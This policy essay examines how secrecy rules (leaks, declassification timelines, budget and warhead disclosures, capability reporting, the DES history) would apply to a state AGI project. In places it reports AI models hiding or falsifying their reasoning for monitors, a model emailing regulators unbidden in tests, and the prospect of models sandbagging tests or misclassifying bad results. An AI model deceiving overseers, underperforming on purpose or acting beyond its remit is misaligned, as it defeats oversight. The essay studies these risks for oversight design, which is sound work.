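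*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November, gave the most detailed account. More than two dozen people told Mills that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the models hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could delay releases.

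All these people risked their jobs, their equity or a lawsuit. In a classified government project, some would have risked prison, and the rest would have needed permission to speak. People with access to the most sensitive intelligence usually sign a lifelong agreement to show the government anything they write about their work before publishing it. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without review, even though the government did not claim it contained classified information.

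| Statement | What it disclosed | Likely treatment inside a classified project |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon's resignation letter | An opinion about the companies' conduct | Probably not a crime, but he would have to submit it for review first |
| Hubinger's reply | A personal estimate of risk, and the lack of an alignment plan | The estimate is probably lawful; the missing plan might count as defense information |
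| Robinson's essay | Criticism of the company's culture | Lawful in general terms after review; reviewers could remove examples |
| The three researchers' alleged sharing | Unspecified internal information | Probably a crime if it concerned what a model could do and the group lacked clearances |
| The accounts given to Mills | Capabilities and safety failures of unreleased models | Probably a crime for most of the sources |

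These are guesses about how prosecutors and courts would apply the law, because nobody has yet faced such a charge over AI. But the statements most likely to be crimes are also the most useful, because voters and lawmakers can do little with an expert's alarm unless they also know what the model did in testing.

### Leaks as a check on an AGI project

Snowden succeeded where courts and committees had failed, but only nearly 12 years after the program began. Hundreds of officials, judges, lawmakers and phone company employees must have known something about it by then, but only the sources for the 2006 story had said much. Oversight of a project cannot rely on someone like Snowden turning up, and a country should not want it to. Leakers choose what to reveal and may misjudge the harm of disclosure, and the public does not see the documents they leave out.

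A leak also depends on an insider understanding what they have seen. Anyone who read the Verizon order could see that it covered every customer. But evidence that a model was deceiving its overseers might be a pattern across thousands of test results, and under compartmentalization few employees would see enough of them to notice. Others might mistake a harmless quirk for a dangerous fault and leak it, and the project might be unable to correct the story without disclosing more.

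Kokotajlo expects a few dozen people to be checking the newest system once AI does most of the research, so the number of possible leakers could also shrink to that group. Investigators say they narrowed their search for the CIA leaker to six people, so a member of such a small group could expect to get caught. A smaller group would also be less likely to include someone who objected strongly enough to take the risk.

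AI agents could in principle report wrongdoing themselves. In tests that Anthropic described in 2025, its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes emailed regulators or journalists about corporate fraud made up for the test, when it had email access and was told to act boldly. No secret project would tolerate this, and it would also be a bad safeguard. A model can misread a situation, a spy could plant false evidence to provoke a leak, and a network with no outside connection would block the message.

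A better replacement would use the records that agents leave. A project can log every command an agent runs and every message it sends to another agent, whereas human researchers may never write down their doubts. Congress could require the project to keep those logs and give an outside inspector a copy that managers could not edit. It could also require agents to send any report of a serious safety problem to the inspector and the project's director at the same time. A model might hide its reasoning from the inspector too, so some human researchers would still need to work on every major safety test and have the right to report their findings directly to Congress.

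## The 25-year declassification rule and the speed of AI development

Most government secrets are supposed to become public eventually. An American official who classifies something has to say when the secrecy will end, and historically valuable records normally open after 25 years unless they are released sooner. A state AGI project would inherit this schedule from agencies whose secrets, such as war plans and the names of spies, often stay sensitive for decades.

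### How a secret expires

The schedule comes from the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The National Security Council began an effort to overhaul the rules in 2022, but it had produced no new policy by the end of 2024, according to the *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) from the Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that supervises classification across the government. The order was still in force in September 2026, when Lauren Harper, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, urged Congress to set the rules by statute instead.

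Only certain officials, 1,661 of them in fiscal 2024, may classify information for the first time. They must choose a date or event for declassification based on how long the information will stay sensitive, and they could choose a date six months away. If they can't settle on a date within ten years, they set it at ten years, or up to 25 if the information seems sensitive enough.

Most documents are classified because they reuse material that is already classified. Anyone with a clearance who summarizes such material in a new document must give it the latest declassification date among its sources. A two-page memo on a failed safety test could stay classified for 25 years because its author quoted one line from a weapons file.

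Classified records of permanent historical value automatically lose their classification on December 31 of the year they turn 25, whether or not anyone has reviewed them. But an agency's head can exempt nine kinds of information, and several would fit an AGI project, including intelligence methods, code systems, advanced weapons technology and current weaknesses in important computer systems. These exemptions normally expire after 50 years. The names of human sources and key design concepts for weapons of mass destruction can stay secret for 75 years, as can other information in extraordinary cases. An appeals panel can approve longer terms.

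Records without permanent historical value may never become public, because they can stay classified until the agency destroys them. If the National Archives agreed that a project's routine training logs had no lasting value, the logs could be destroyed before any outsider read them. Nuclear Restricted Data also has no automatic declassification date, because the executive order cannot override the Atomic Energy Act.

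### A training decision from December 2026

Suppose that in December 2026 an official at a state AGI project classifies a decision to continue a training run despite a warning sign. The order allows several release dates.

| Rule | When the record opens |
|---|---|
| Date chosen by the official | Any time up to December 2051 |
| 10-year default | December 2036 |
| 25-year automatic rule | December 31, 2051 |
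| 25-year rule, for a record in a continuing file | As late as December 31, 2061 |
| Exemption at 25 years | As late as December 31, 2076 |
| Exemption at 50 years | As late as December 31, 2101 |

The fourth row exists because agencies may treat a file that spans up to ten years as a single unit and count the 25 years from its newest record.

Even ten years, the earliest standard declassification date, is a long time in AI development. Anthropic was offering Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and had released Fable 5.2 by November. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Fable 5.2 then beat the previous record by five points. At 14 points a year, the best score would rise by 140 points in ten years, equal to 28 improvements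 of that size, and by 350 points in 25 years. The trend may not last that long, but it would have to slow enormously for a ten-year-old training decision to still be relevant to the newest models.

A similar decision made in December 2016 would only now become public. It would predate the transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that today's language models use.

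The capability would probably stop being rare long before the records were opened. Epoch estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best models by about three months on average, and they were still only months behind in late 2026. A government project might have a longer lead than a private company, but the public could still be running equally capable models for most of the decade in which the record of how officials handled the first one stayed closed.

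### Twelve hundred appeals

Before the 25 years are up, a member of the public can use "mandatory declassification review" to ask an agency to review a particular document and release whatever no longer needs protection. The agency need not do so if it has reviewed the document within the past two years. Material written by the sitting president's White House staff is exempt, so the public could not use this process to get their records of a decision until the president left office.

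A requester who loses at the agency can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose members come from the main national security departments and the National Archives. In fiscal 2024 the panel decided 14 appeals and closed another 44 that were withdrawn or did not qualify. About 1,200 appeals were pending. At that rate, the panel would need more than 20 years to decide or close those appeals, even if nobody filed another.

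Two of the cases the panel decided had case numbers from 2014 and 2015, which suggests a wait of about ten years. One concerned American involvement in Laos in 1961. The government had withheld those documents completely, and the panel released all of them. Across the 14 appeals, the panel released 20 of 33 documents in full and six in part, so many requesters had waited years for papers that no longer needed protection.

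Nobody knows how fast the volume of classified records is growing. Harper notes that the last government-wide count, for 2017, recorded 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones, which are made by copying material that is already classified. The Information Security Oversight Office then stopped reporting the numbers because the agencies' data were so poor. In 2024 agencies had the equivalent of 1,384 full-time employees working on declassification, or about one for every 35,000 derivative decisions made in 2017. The office's inspectors checked 161 classified documents that year and found errors in 34 percent, including wrong expiry terms.

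Harper considers referrals between agencies the main bottleneck in declassifying historical records. The National Archives cannot declassify another agency's secrets, so it sends each file back to the agency that wrote it, which may refer parts to several more. She proposes letting the Archives open records on its own after 25 years, and requiring agencies to spend at least 10 percent as much on declassification as they do on classification. Both ideas would help historians, but the Archives would still have to wait 25 years before it could open an AGI project's records on its own.

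### Machines that review secrets

Agencies have begun to use AI on the declassification backlog. The State Department found that it had more old diplomatic cables than people could review, so it started a pilot in 2022 and had reviewed 450,000 cables with AI assistance by June 2024.

The Pentagon wants to automate classification as well. In October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial of an Air Force system called ACME within six months, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). If the trial succeeds, ACME will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions. The department had a paper backlog of roughly 140 million pages, according to an earlier notice to contractors. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told DefenseScoop that automation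 could reduce mislabeling but could also make mistakes faster. An adversary might also piece together a secret from many harmless documents released at once.

An AGI project would need such tools more than most agencies, because AI agents can write far more than human staff, and every message that restates a secret becomes another classified record. But the project should not use the model it is testing to decide which test results stay secret, because a model that hid its reasoning from its overseers could also hide a bad result by marking it Top Secret.

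Faster review would not shorten the schedule either. A machine that correctly applied a 25-year term would keep the record closed for 25 years.

### What came out on the 25th anniversary of September 11

The Public Interest Declassification Board is a nine-member body that advises the president and Congress on which historical secrets to release. One of its priorities was a roughly 7,000-word summary of the material on al-Qaeda in the president's daily intelligence briefings from the three years before the September 11 attacks. The commission that investigated the attacks had compiled the summary and wanted its own records opened as fully as possible.

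The Public Interest Declassification Board pressed for the release in public meetings and wrote to the president in 2021 and June 2026, according to its *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records* (2026). The summary came out on September 11, 2026, after what the board's *Long-Sought 9/11 Records Now Declassified and Available to the Public* (2026) describes as nearly two decades of advocacy. The CIA released 71 items from the briefings the same day. The board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) had called the difficulty of opening such records "emblematic of broader systemic deficiencies".

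Historians and the families of victims can learn a lot from these papers. Voters could not use them to judge the presidents who received the briefings, because both had left office long before the papers became public. Records of an AGI project would have the same limitation if they were opened in 2051.

Presidents can release secrets much faster when they want to. In July 2026 President Trump said Bill Pulte, then acting director of national intelligence, could declassify "whatever" he wanted (DiMolfetta, *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*, 2026). A former official warned that careless releases could expose hacking tools or get people killed. Official discretion is also a poor substitute for a schedule because officials can release the documents that make them look good and keep the rest classified.

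### How quickly surveillance court opinions came out

The United States has one faster system, under the USA Freedom Act of 2015, which requires the government to publish the surveillance court's important opinions. The court's rulings on Section 702, the law on collecting foreigners' communications, show how long publication takes.

| Date of opinion | Date of public release | Delay |
|---|---|---|
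| November 6, 2015 | April 19, 2016 | 5 months |
| April 26, 2017 | May 11, 2017 | 15 days |
| October 18, 2018 | October 8, 2019 | Nearly 12 months |
| December 6, 2019 | September 4, 2020 | 9 months |
| November 18, 2020 | April 26, 2021 | 5 months |
| April 21, 2022 | May 19, 2023 | 13 months |
| April 11, 2023 | July 21, 2023 | 3 months |

The published versions redact operational details, but readers can follow most of the legal reasoning and see where the FBI or NSA broke the rules. The 2022 opinion described improper FBI searches for information about Americans. It came out eleven months before Congress voted on renewing Section 702, so lawmakers could use it in the debate, and they tightened the rules on such searches. The 2018 opinion, which found that some FBI procedures violated the law and the Constitution, was less useful because Congress had renewed Section 702 nine months before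 the ruling and did not have to vote again for years.

The 2015 act set no deadline. In 2024 Congress gave officials 180 days to finish the review, but the 180 days start when they begin the review, not when the court rules, so they can delay starting.

A similar rule would suit the legal opinions and safety reviews of an AGI project. It would have to be quicker, since a project could train and start using a new model within 13 months. It would also need written documents to apply to. The surveillance court has to rule on the program every year, but a project director could approve a risky training run in a conversation, so Congress would have to require a written decision before each large run.

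### Opening records sooner

Congress or the president could set short fixed terms for secrecy, such as two years for training decisions. Executive Order 13526 already lets officials choose such dates, and nobody has to certify that a date has arrived. The difficulty is keeping officials from extending the terms. The White House's *Highlights of the New Executive Order on Classified National Security Information* (1995) announced a ten-year limit on most new secrets and automatic release of most old ones after 25 years. Later presidents moved the first deadline for old records from 2000 to the end of 2006 and added exemptions, and relatively few high-level records came out, as David found in *Can We Finally See Those Records?*. Extensions would be harder if an outside body had to approve each one and the number of extensions were published.

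A rival at the frontier would gain little from two-year-old methods. If methods kept improving as fast as they did from 2012 to 2023, the newest ones would need only an eighth as much computing for the same performance. A country several years behind would gain more from the old methods. Model weights should not be declassified automatically, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen stays dangerous even when better models exist.

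Another trigger for disclosure is a public model matching the secret one. The project would then have to disclose what its model could do and when it could first do it. The NSA or the Commerce Department's testing center could certify the match, but both report to the president, so an outside evaluator with access to the secret scores would be more credible. The project could evade the rule by testing its model badly or by insisting that a match include one unusual skill that no public model has. The government could also prevent a match by taking public models offline, as it did with two of Anthropic's in June 2026, or by merging the leading labs into its own project, which might leave no American public model to catch up. A rival would mainly learn from the disclosure how long the project had been ahead, since it could already test the public model itself.

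Tying release to deployment would give the public an earlier warning if the law defined deployment broadly enough that officials couldn't describe years of use as a pilot. The definition should include any work besides testing, especially using the model to build its successor. An inspector could use the computing logs to certify when deployment began. News of the deployment could help the rival, particularly if the United States planned to use the model to break into the rival's networks. The disclosure could name the general capability and leave out the target, but even that might prompt the rival to strengthen its defenses.

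Rules and major decisions are the easiest things to release early. The project could publish its rules for using and stopping the model on the day they take effect, and keep the technical reasons secret for longer. Executive Order 13526 already tells officials that when only a small part of a document is classified, they should put that part in a separate annex whenever practicable. An inspector general could certify that staff followed the published rules.

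Officials could still evade this by interpreting a public rule in secret, as they did with Section 215, or by declining to publish documents they had never classified. In 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress to let the defense secretary withhold "controlled unclassified information" from public-records requests, according to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*. The law would therefore have to require publication, not just declassification, and make any unpublished interpretation invalid. A rival reading the rules might learn that a cyberattack needed the president's signature, which could help it guess how quickly the United States would respond, but it would not learn how to build the model.

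## Intelligence budgets and warhead counts: publishing size without secrets

A government can publish one number about a secret program, such as its cost, and keep the details classified. The United States now publishes its total intelligence spending every year and has occasionally published the number of nuclear warheads it holds. Officials resisted both disclosures for decades, and a CIA director swore in court that releasing the spending total would help foreign governments.

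### The fight over the intelligence total

The Constitution requires the government to regularly publish an account of its spending. But from the late 1940s Congress hid most intelligence money inside the defense budget, and a 1949 law let the CIA receive funds through other agencies' accounts. A taxpayer sued to strike down that law. In *United States et al. v. Richardson* (1974), the Supreme Court held that he could not bring the case because he had suffered no injury particular to him, so it did not decide whether the secrecy was constitutional.

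Congress did not settle the question either. The Senate intelligence committee voted in 1977, by one vote, to publish a total for intelligence spending, but the full Senate did not act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Spending*. The House committee held its own hearings and unanimously found no persuasive reason to publish anything.

In 1996 a bipartisan commission recommended releasing the total intelligence budget, and President Clinton agreed that this would do no harm but left the release to Congress. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) requested the number under FOIA and then sued. The CIA released that year's total, $26.6 billion, on October 15, 1997, the day it had to justify its refusal to the court. The CIA's *DCI Statement on FY97 Intelligence Budget* (1997) promised "a firm line" at that single figure, with nothing about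 particular agencies or programs. The CIA released the next year's total, $26.7 billion, in March 1998, after Aftergood threatened to sue again.

The CIA refused to release a third budget total. The *Declaration of George J. Tenet*, written by the agency's director in April 1999, argued that a change from one year to the next would show foreign governments how the United States rated its own intelligence. They could match the change to press reports about particular programs. They could also shift money from finding out the total to spying on something else. A skilled analyst, he wrote, could use the number to find where Congress had hidden the money. Tenet classified the total as Confidential, the lowest level.

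Aftergood's lawyer, Kate Martin, replied in *Plaintiff's Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Opposition to Summary Judgment* (Martin, 1999) that the same reasoning would have ruled out releasing the two totals Tenet had already made public. Britain and Australia published their own totals. The total also combined hundreds of programs, and the list of what counted as intelligence varied from year to year, so nobody could work backward from it. John Pike, a budget analyst and colleague of Aftergood's, had tried with the official totals for 1997 and 1998 but could not find the money in the published budget.

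Martin also accused the CIA of hiding a large increase. Tenet had explained that he could release the 1998 total because it had changed by less than 0.4 percent. Under that rule, the public would learn the total only in years when it had barely changed.

Judge Thomas Hogan ruled for the CIA that November. He wrote that releasing the budget total for a third year in a row would give adversaries "too much trend information", according to a later filing on the FAS website. Aftergood lost again in 2004 over the 2002 total. In 2005 a judge let the CIA withhold its budgets from as far back as 1947. The agency had to release only the 1963 budget, because it had already done so by accident, the Reporters Committee's *Public denied access to CIA's decades-old budget information* (2005) reported.

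### What happened after 2007

The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks wanted the totals published, and in 2007 Congress passed a law requiring it. The director of national intelligence must now release the national intelligence total within 30 days of the end of each fiscal year. The first was $43.5 billion. Officials at first still insisted that the total for 2006 was properly classified, which FAS's *Intel Budget Disclosure and the Myths of Secrecy* found hard to reconcile with publishing the one for 2007. It now appears in an official table, ODNI's *U.S. Intelligence Community Budget*, at $40.9 billion. (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.)

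The law did not cover military intelligence. James Clapper, who became director in 2010, told senators that releasing only part of the spending had been "a bit disingenuous", as Aftergood (2010) recalled in *A New Milestone in Intelligence Budget Disclosure*. Clapper persuaded the defense secretary to disclose the military part too. The combined total was $80.1 billion for fiscal 2010 and $101.1 billion for fiscal 2025. On October 30, the Pentagon released the military figure for fiscal 2026, which was $30.9 billion, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026).

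Opponents had made two main predictions besides Tenet's. The first was that one disclosure would lead to others. Senator Ted Stevens said in 2004 that once the government revealed one number, demands for more would follow within minutes. Demands did follow, but the government mostly resisted them and still does not publish totals for the CIA or the NSA. Newspapers obtained a detailed breakdown in 2013 from Edward Snowden's files, not from an official release.

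The second prediction was that a visible total would invite cuts. Spending did fall, from $80.1 billion in 2010 to $66.8 billion in 2015. Publication may have made the cuts easier, but the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were also winding down and Congress was cutting defense generally. Intelligence spending stayed at about 11 percent of the defense budget over the following decade, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Spending Trends* (2024), so publishing the total does not seem to have made intelligence a special target.

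No official appears to have publicly identified any damage from publishing the totals. That alone is weak evidence that publication is safe, because a foreign government that learned something useful would not announce it, and an American official who noticed might have to keep quiet. Better evidence is that the Pentagon has released totals for its intelligence appropriation going back to 2007, though no statute requires it to, and says each year that doing so does not endanger any classified activity.

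The benefits have been modest too. When the 2010 total came out, Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, could say publicly that spending had doubled since 2001 and had reached "an unacceptable level" (Newsday). She would have known the figure anyway, but publication let voters check her complaint. Aftergood (2010), in *Intel Budget Disclosure*, hoped that publishing both the request and the appropriation would let Congress pass a separate intelligence budget and stop hiding the money in the Pentagon's. Both figures have been public for more than a decade, but most of the money is still in the Pentagon's budget.

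The latest requests show that a budget total reveals little about the reasons for the spending. The Pentagon asked for $50.0 billion for military intelligence for fiscal 2027, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*. A year earlier it had asked for $33.6 billion. Anyone can now ask why the request grew by nearly half, but the Pentagon has said only that the request matches the secretary's priorities.

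### Counting warheads

The government has published warhead counts less regularly, because their release depends on who is president. The Obama administration was the first to publish the current size of the stockpile, announcing in 2010 that the United States had 5,113 warheads. The first Trump administration released the 2017 count at the request of FAS, then refused to release later ones. The Biden administration published the missing counts in October 2021, then nothing more until July 2024, when the Department of Energy (2024) put the stockpile at 3,748 warheads as of September 2023. That appears to be the latest official count. *Just How Many Nuclear Weapons Does The U.S. Actually Have?* (Rogoway, 2024) describes the government as having swung between openness and total secrecy.

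A series of annual counts is more interesting than the count for a single year. In 2021, the Biden administration published the counts that had been withheld, which showed that the stockpile had grown by 20 warheads between 2018 and 2019. The government did not explain the increase, which was only the second reported since the end of the Cold War. FAS's *After Trump Secrecy, Biden Administration Restores US Nuclear Weapons Transparency* suggested that the extra warheads might be new low-yield warheads for submarine missiles, which had gone into production in February 2019, but could not confirm it.

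The 2024 figures showed a different trend, a slowdown in dismantlement. FAS's *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency* reports that the United States dismantled 354 retired warheads in 2017 but only 69 in 2023. Officials who want credit for disarmament have to accept such comparisons, but they can also make favorable ones. The Department of Energy pointed out that the stockpile was 88 percent smaller than at its 1967 peak, and said that openness helps efforts to limit nuclear weapons.

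As with the budget, no harm from publishing these counts has come to light. A warhead count is of very little use to an enemy, since it does not show where the warheads are or how they work. But because the releases were irregular, citizens learned about the 2019 increase two years late, after the 2020 election.

### Surveillance statistics and what they count

The intelligence agencies publish more detailed figures on surveillance. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), the thirteenth in a yearly series, gives counts for 2025 under several legal powers, including court-approved surveillance, national security letters (FBI demands for customer records) and Section 702. With several related counts, a reader can notice when one rises as another falls. ODNI acknowledged in its summary that the number of foreigners targeted under Section 702 rose in 2025.

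The best-known number in the series is how often the FBI searched the Section 702 collection for information about Americans, and people have argued for years about what it means. For 2021 the government reported up to 3.4 million searches. The FBI said more than half came from a single investigation into suspected Russian hacking, in which agents had searched for possible victims. The government then changed its method to count each search term once, however many times an agent used it. Under the new method, the total for 2022 was 119,383.

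The count of search terms cannot show how many people the FBI looked up, because one American may have a phone number and three email addresses, and the legal term "U.S. person" also includes American companies. Nor can it show whether the FBI had a good reason for its searches. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, an official fact sheet, highlights a 94 percent drop between 2022 and 2025, but it also shows a rise of about a third between 2024 and 2025. Both figures are correct, so someone arguing about Section 702 can cite whichever they prefer.

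A government that chooses which statistics to publish will tend to choose those it can defend. Officials have declined for years to estimate how many Americans' messages the program collects, which several senators consider the more important number.

### Figures a state AGI project could publish

A law could require a state AGI project to publish a short list of figures each year, using definitions its managers could not change.

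| Figure | What outsiders could judge from it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | The project's size next to other programs | Managers can move costs to another agency |
| Electricity used | How fast the project is growing | Includes running models as well as training them |
| Chips, by type | How much computing the project could do | May leave out rented or allied sites |
| Total training compute | Whether its models are likely to be at the frontier | Better methods get more from the same compute |
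| Cleared staff, and how many may test the newest model | How few people know about the latest system | Does not show whether they are free to object |
| Serious safety incidents | Whether problems are becoming more common | A low count may mean poor monitoring |
| Test results by broad capability | What the models can do | Weak tests give low scores |

The case for publishing spending is weaker for a state AGI project than it was for intelligence as a whole. Martin's best argument was that the intelligence total combined hundreds of programs. An AGI project would be one program, and a rival could infer from a sudden jump in its budget that a new method had worked. Tenet's objection about trends would be stronger than it was in 1999. Rounding the figures and publishing them a year late would remove most of the danger, but Congress would still need the exact figures on time.

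### Estimating the compute of a one-gigawatt site

A rival could estimate much of this without any official figures. If it knows that a site draws one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and that a training run lasted 100 days, it can calculate that the site used 2.4 billion kilowatt-hours during the run.

The first step is to find the number of chips. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, draws around 120 to 130 kilowatts, or a little under 1.8 kilowatts per chip. Cooling, networking and power supply losses bring that to about 2 kilowatts.

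Number of chips = site power ÷ power per chip = 1,000,000 kW ÷ 2 kW = 500,000

According to Nvidia's specifications, each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic often used for training. No training run reaches that peak, because chips spend time waiting for data from one another. Meta reported reaching 38 to 43 percent of the peak when it trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, so 40 percent is a reasonable guess. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds.

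Training compute = 500,000 × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 4.3 × 10^27 operations

That is about 43 times the threshold at which California's law starts to cover a model. But each input is uncertain.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power per chip, with cooling | 2.5 kW | 2 kW | 1.7 kW |
| Number of chips | 400,000 | 500,000 | 590,000 |
| Peak operations per second per chip | 2.5 × 10^15 | 2.5 × 10^15 | 5 × 10^15 (8-bit arithmetic) |
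| Share of peak achieved | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| Training compute | 2.2 × 10^27 | 4.3 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^28 |

The high estimate is about six times the low one. The range would widen if the rival did not know which chips the site used, since a newer generation does more work for the same power. The rival would also have to guess how long the run lasted and whether it used the whole site. If half the chips were running existing models to answer questions, the estimate would be double the true figure.

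### What secrecy about scale still protects

The power draw is hard to hide. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of private data centers from satellite images, building permits and company statements, partly by looking at the centers' cooling equipment. A foreign intelligence service can do this at least as well, and the specialists Harris and Harris interviewed did not think the United States could conceal a project of this size. Utility filings, grid connections and new transmission lines would give further clues, often a year or more before the site opened.

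The project could still keep secret the type of chip, how efficiently it used the chips, and when a particular run began. It could also hide which of several ordinary-looking data centers it used, because satellite images don't show who rents a building. Publishing an annual total would reveal none of this. It would narrow a rival's sixfold uncertainty to a fairly precise number, which would help the rival, though probably not much. The rival would still not know how good the model was, because that also depends on the project's methods.

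American citizens could buy the same satellite images, but an estimate is much less useful to them than to a foreign general, who can act on a range. If a senator mentions an outside estimate in a hearing, officials may reply that they can neither confirm nor deny it, and a senator with a clearance who knows the true figure has to stay silent. The main effect of publishing an official number is that senators can discuss it openly.

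Even exact figures on size would leave out the most important facts about the project. The same half-million chips could train a model to design medicines or to break into foreign networks. A safe model and a deceptive one could use the same amount of electricity. The figures also would not show who could give the model orders. A short period of extra training could make a large model much more dangerous while barely changing the annual total.

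### How to word a capability disclosure

The public would need a capability disclosure to learn what the model can do, and Kokotajlo wants developers to make those too. The project could state only whether the model had crossed a fixed threshold in, say, hacking or biology, or it could place the model in one of five or six capability bands. It could also publish the model's scores on tests that anyone can run on public models, or compare the model with human experts.

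A threshold gives the least away, but it stops being informative once a model has crossed it. The public would hear nothing more while the model became ten times better. Scores on public tests are the most useful to outsiders and tell a rival exactly how far behind it is. Bands are a sensible compromise if the top one leaves room for growth. A disclosure about hacking might then read:

> In tests completed in March, the model broke into well-defended practice networks without human help in more than half of its attempts. An inspector from outside the project chose the networks and watched the tests. The project has not used the model outside testing.

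The first sentence would warn both hospitals and rivals, but it would not reveal which flaws the model had used or how the project had trained it. The statement also omits any comparison with the best public model, because that would help a rival more than a hospital. Officials would be most tempted to misstate the last sentence, and an inspector would need the computing logs to verify it because a score cannot prove it.

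The timing of a report can reveal as much as its wording. If the project published only when it had a breakthrough, each announcement would reveal that it had one. A long silence might also be revealing, as it was to Flerov when the fission papers stopped. A report on the same date every quarter, covering every category, even those with no change, would reveal less.

Outsiders could check some claims without direct access to the model. They could submit problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to verify, such as proving a theorem or finding flaws planted in software. The project would have to show that people had not solved them, perhaps by answering within minutes. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of its full test report, a short code that would change if anyone altered the text. When the report became public years later, anyone could confirm that officials had not rewritten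 it.

These methods can prove that a model is at least as capable as the project says, but a government is more likely to understate what its model can do. It could submit a weaker model, or instruct the real one to fail the tests. The warhead count has the same problem, since nobody outside the government can confirm that there were 3,748. Arms control inspectors have worked on ways to examine a warhead without learning its design. An inspector of AI models would similarly need to enter the building, choose the model and run the tests.

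## The Data Encryption Standard: publishing safety results while keeping the reasons secret

Someone inside a secret AGI project may learn something that every AI developer needs to know, for example that a common training method teaches models to hide their reasoning. The government could publish the warning and keep the evidence secret. In the 1970s, the NSA gave advice about a public cipher while keeping its reasons secret. Part of the advice was excellent, but outsiders could not confirm that for almost two decades. In the 2000s, the agency promoted another standard that probably contained a back door, and to outsiders this bad advice looked much like the good advice.

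### A public cipher with unexplained tables

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked for a cipher to protect the government's unclassified data. It wanted to publish every detail of the method, so that security would depend only on each user's secret key. The bureau had no cryptographers, according to *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022), so the NSA evaluated the entries. The NSA decided not to enter a cipher of its own. "We felt there wouldn't be a lot of trust," an agency official explained in Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011). IBM's design won and became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

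DES scrambles a message in blocks of 64 bits over sixteen rounds. In each round, half of the block passes through eight lookup tables called S-boxes, which each replace six bits with four. The other steps only move bits around or combine them in simple ways, so the cipher would be easy to break if the tables were badly chosen. IBM changed the tables while the NSA was evaluating the design. According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, the main designer, Walter Tuchman, said at a public workshop that he changed them partly to meet a security requirement he had not known about before. IBM withheld some of its design rules because the NSA had asked it to keep some information quiet. Critics suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the tables that only it could use.

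Critics also objected to the 56-bit key, which was shorter than the 64 bits IBM had wanted. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so trying them all would take 256 times as much work with a 64-bit key.

In late 1977, staff of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence investigated and wrote a classified study. The committee's public *Unclassified Summary* (1978) said that the NSA had "indirectly assisted" with the tables but had not tampered with the design, and that it had "convinced" IBM that a shorter key was sufficient. Kostyuk and Landau write that an internal NSA history later confirmed that pressure from the agency had forced IBM to accept 56 bits. The committee was right about the tables but made the argument over the key sound friendlier than it was. Readers in 1978 could not tell which of the two statements was more reliable.

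Outsiders could at least check for themselves whether the key was long enough, because anyone can count the possible keys and estimate the price of a computer to search them. At a 1976 workshop, one scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine would be able to try every key in a day. The critics were right that the price of a search would fall. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) built a machine for no more than $250,000 that found a key in four or five days on average.

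### What IBM and the NSA kept quiet

Coppersmith, who had helped design the tables at IBM, finally explained them in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). The team had known since 1974 about a powerful technique for breaking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and had designed the tables to resist it.

The attacker gets the target's machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a few chosen bits. Inside the cipher, an operation called XOR combines each message with the secret key. XOR compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Both messages meet the same key, so when the attacker compares them, the key cancels out:

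(message A XOR key) XOR (message B XOR key) = message A XOR message B

The attacker therefore knows how the two inputs to a table differ without knowing the key. For a given input difference, some output differences are more likely than others. For one input difference to the first table, only 8 of the 16 possible output differences ever occur, and one occurs a quarter of the time. By chaining likely differences over many rounds, the attacker can predict how the two encrypted messages will differ. Pairs that match the prediction reveal parts of the key.

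IBM's rules made long strings of likely differences rare. For example, changing one input bit of a table had to change at least two output bits, which spread the difference to more tables in later rounds. For the most promising pattern that remained, the designers kept the chance of success over two rounds down to 35 in 8,192, or about 1 in 234. An attack on the full cipher needs the pattern to hold for twelve rounds, or six times in a row:

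Message pairs needed ≈ 234^6 ≈ 1.6 × 10^14

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir independently worked out the attack starting in 1988 and published it in the early 1990s. They estimated that it would take about this many chosen messages. The target's own machine would have to encrypt all of them, which made the attack impractical.

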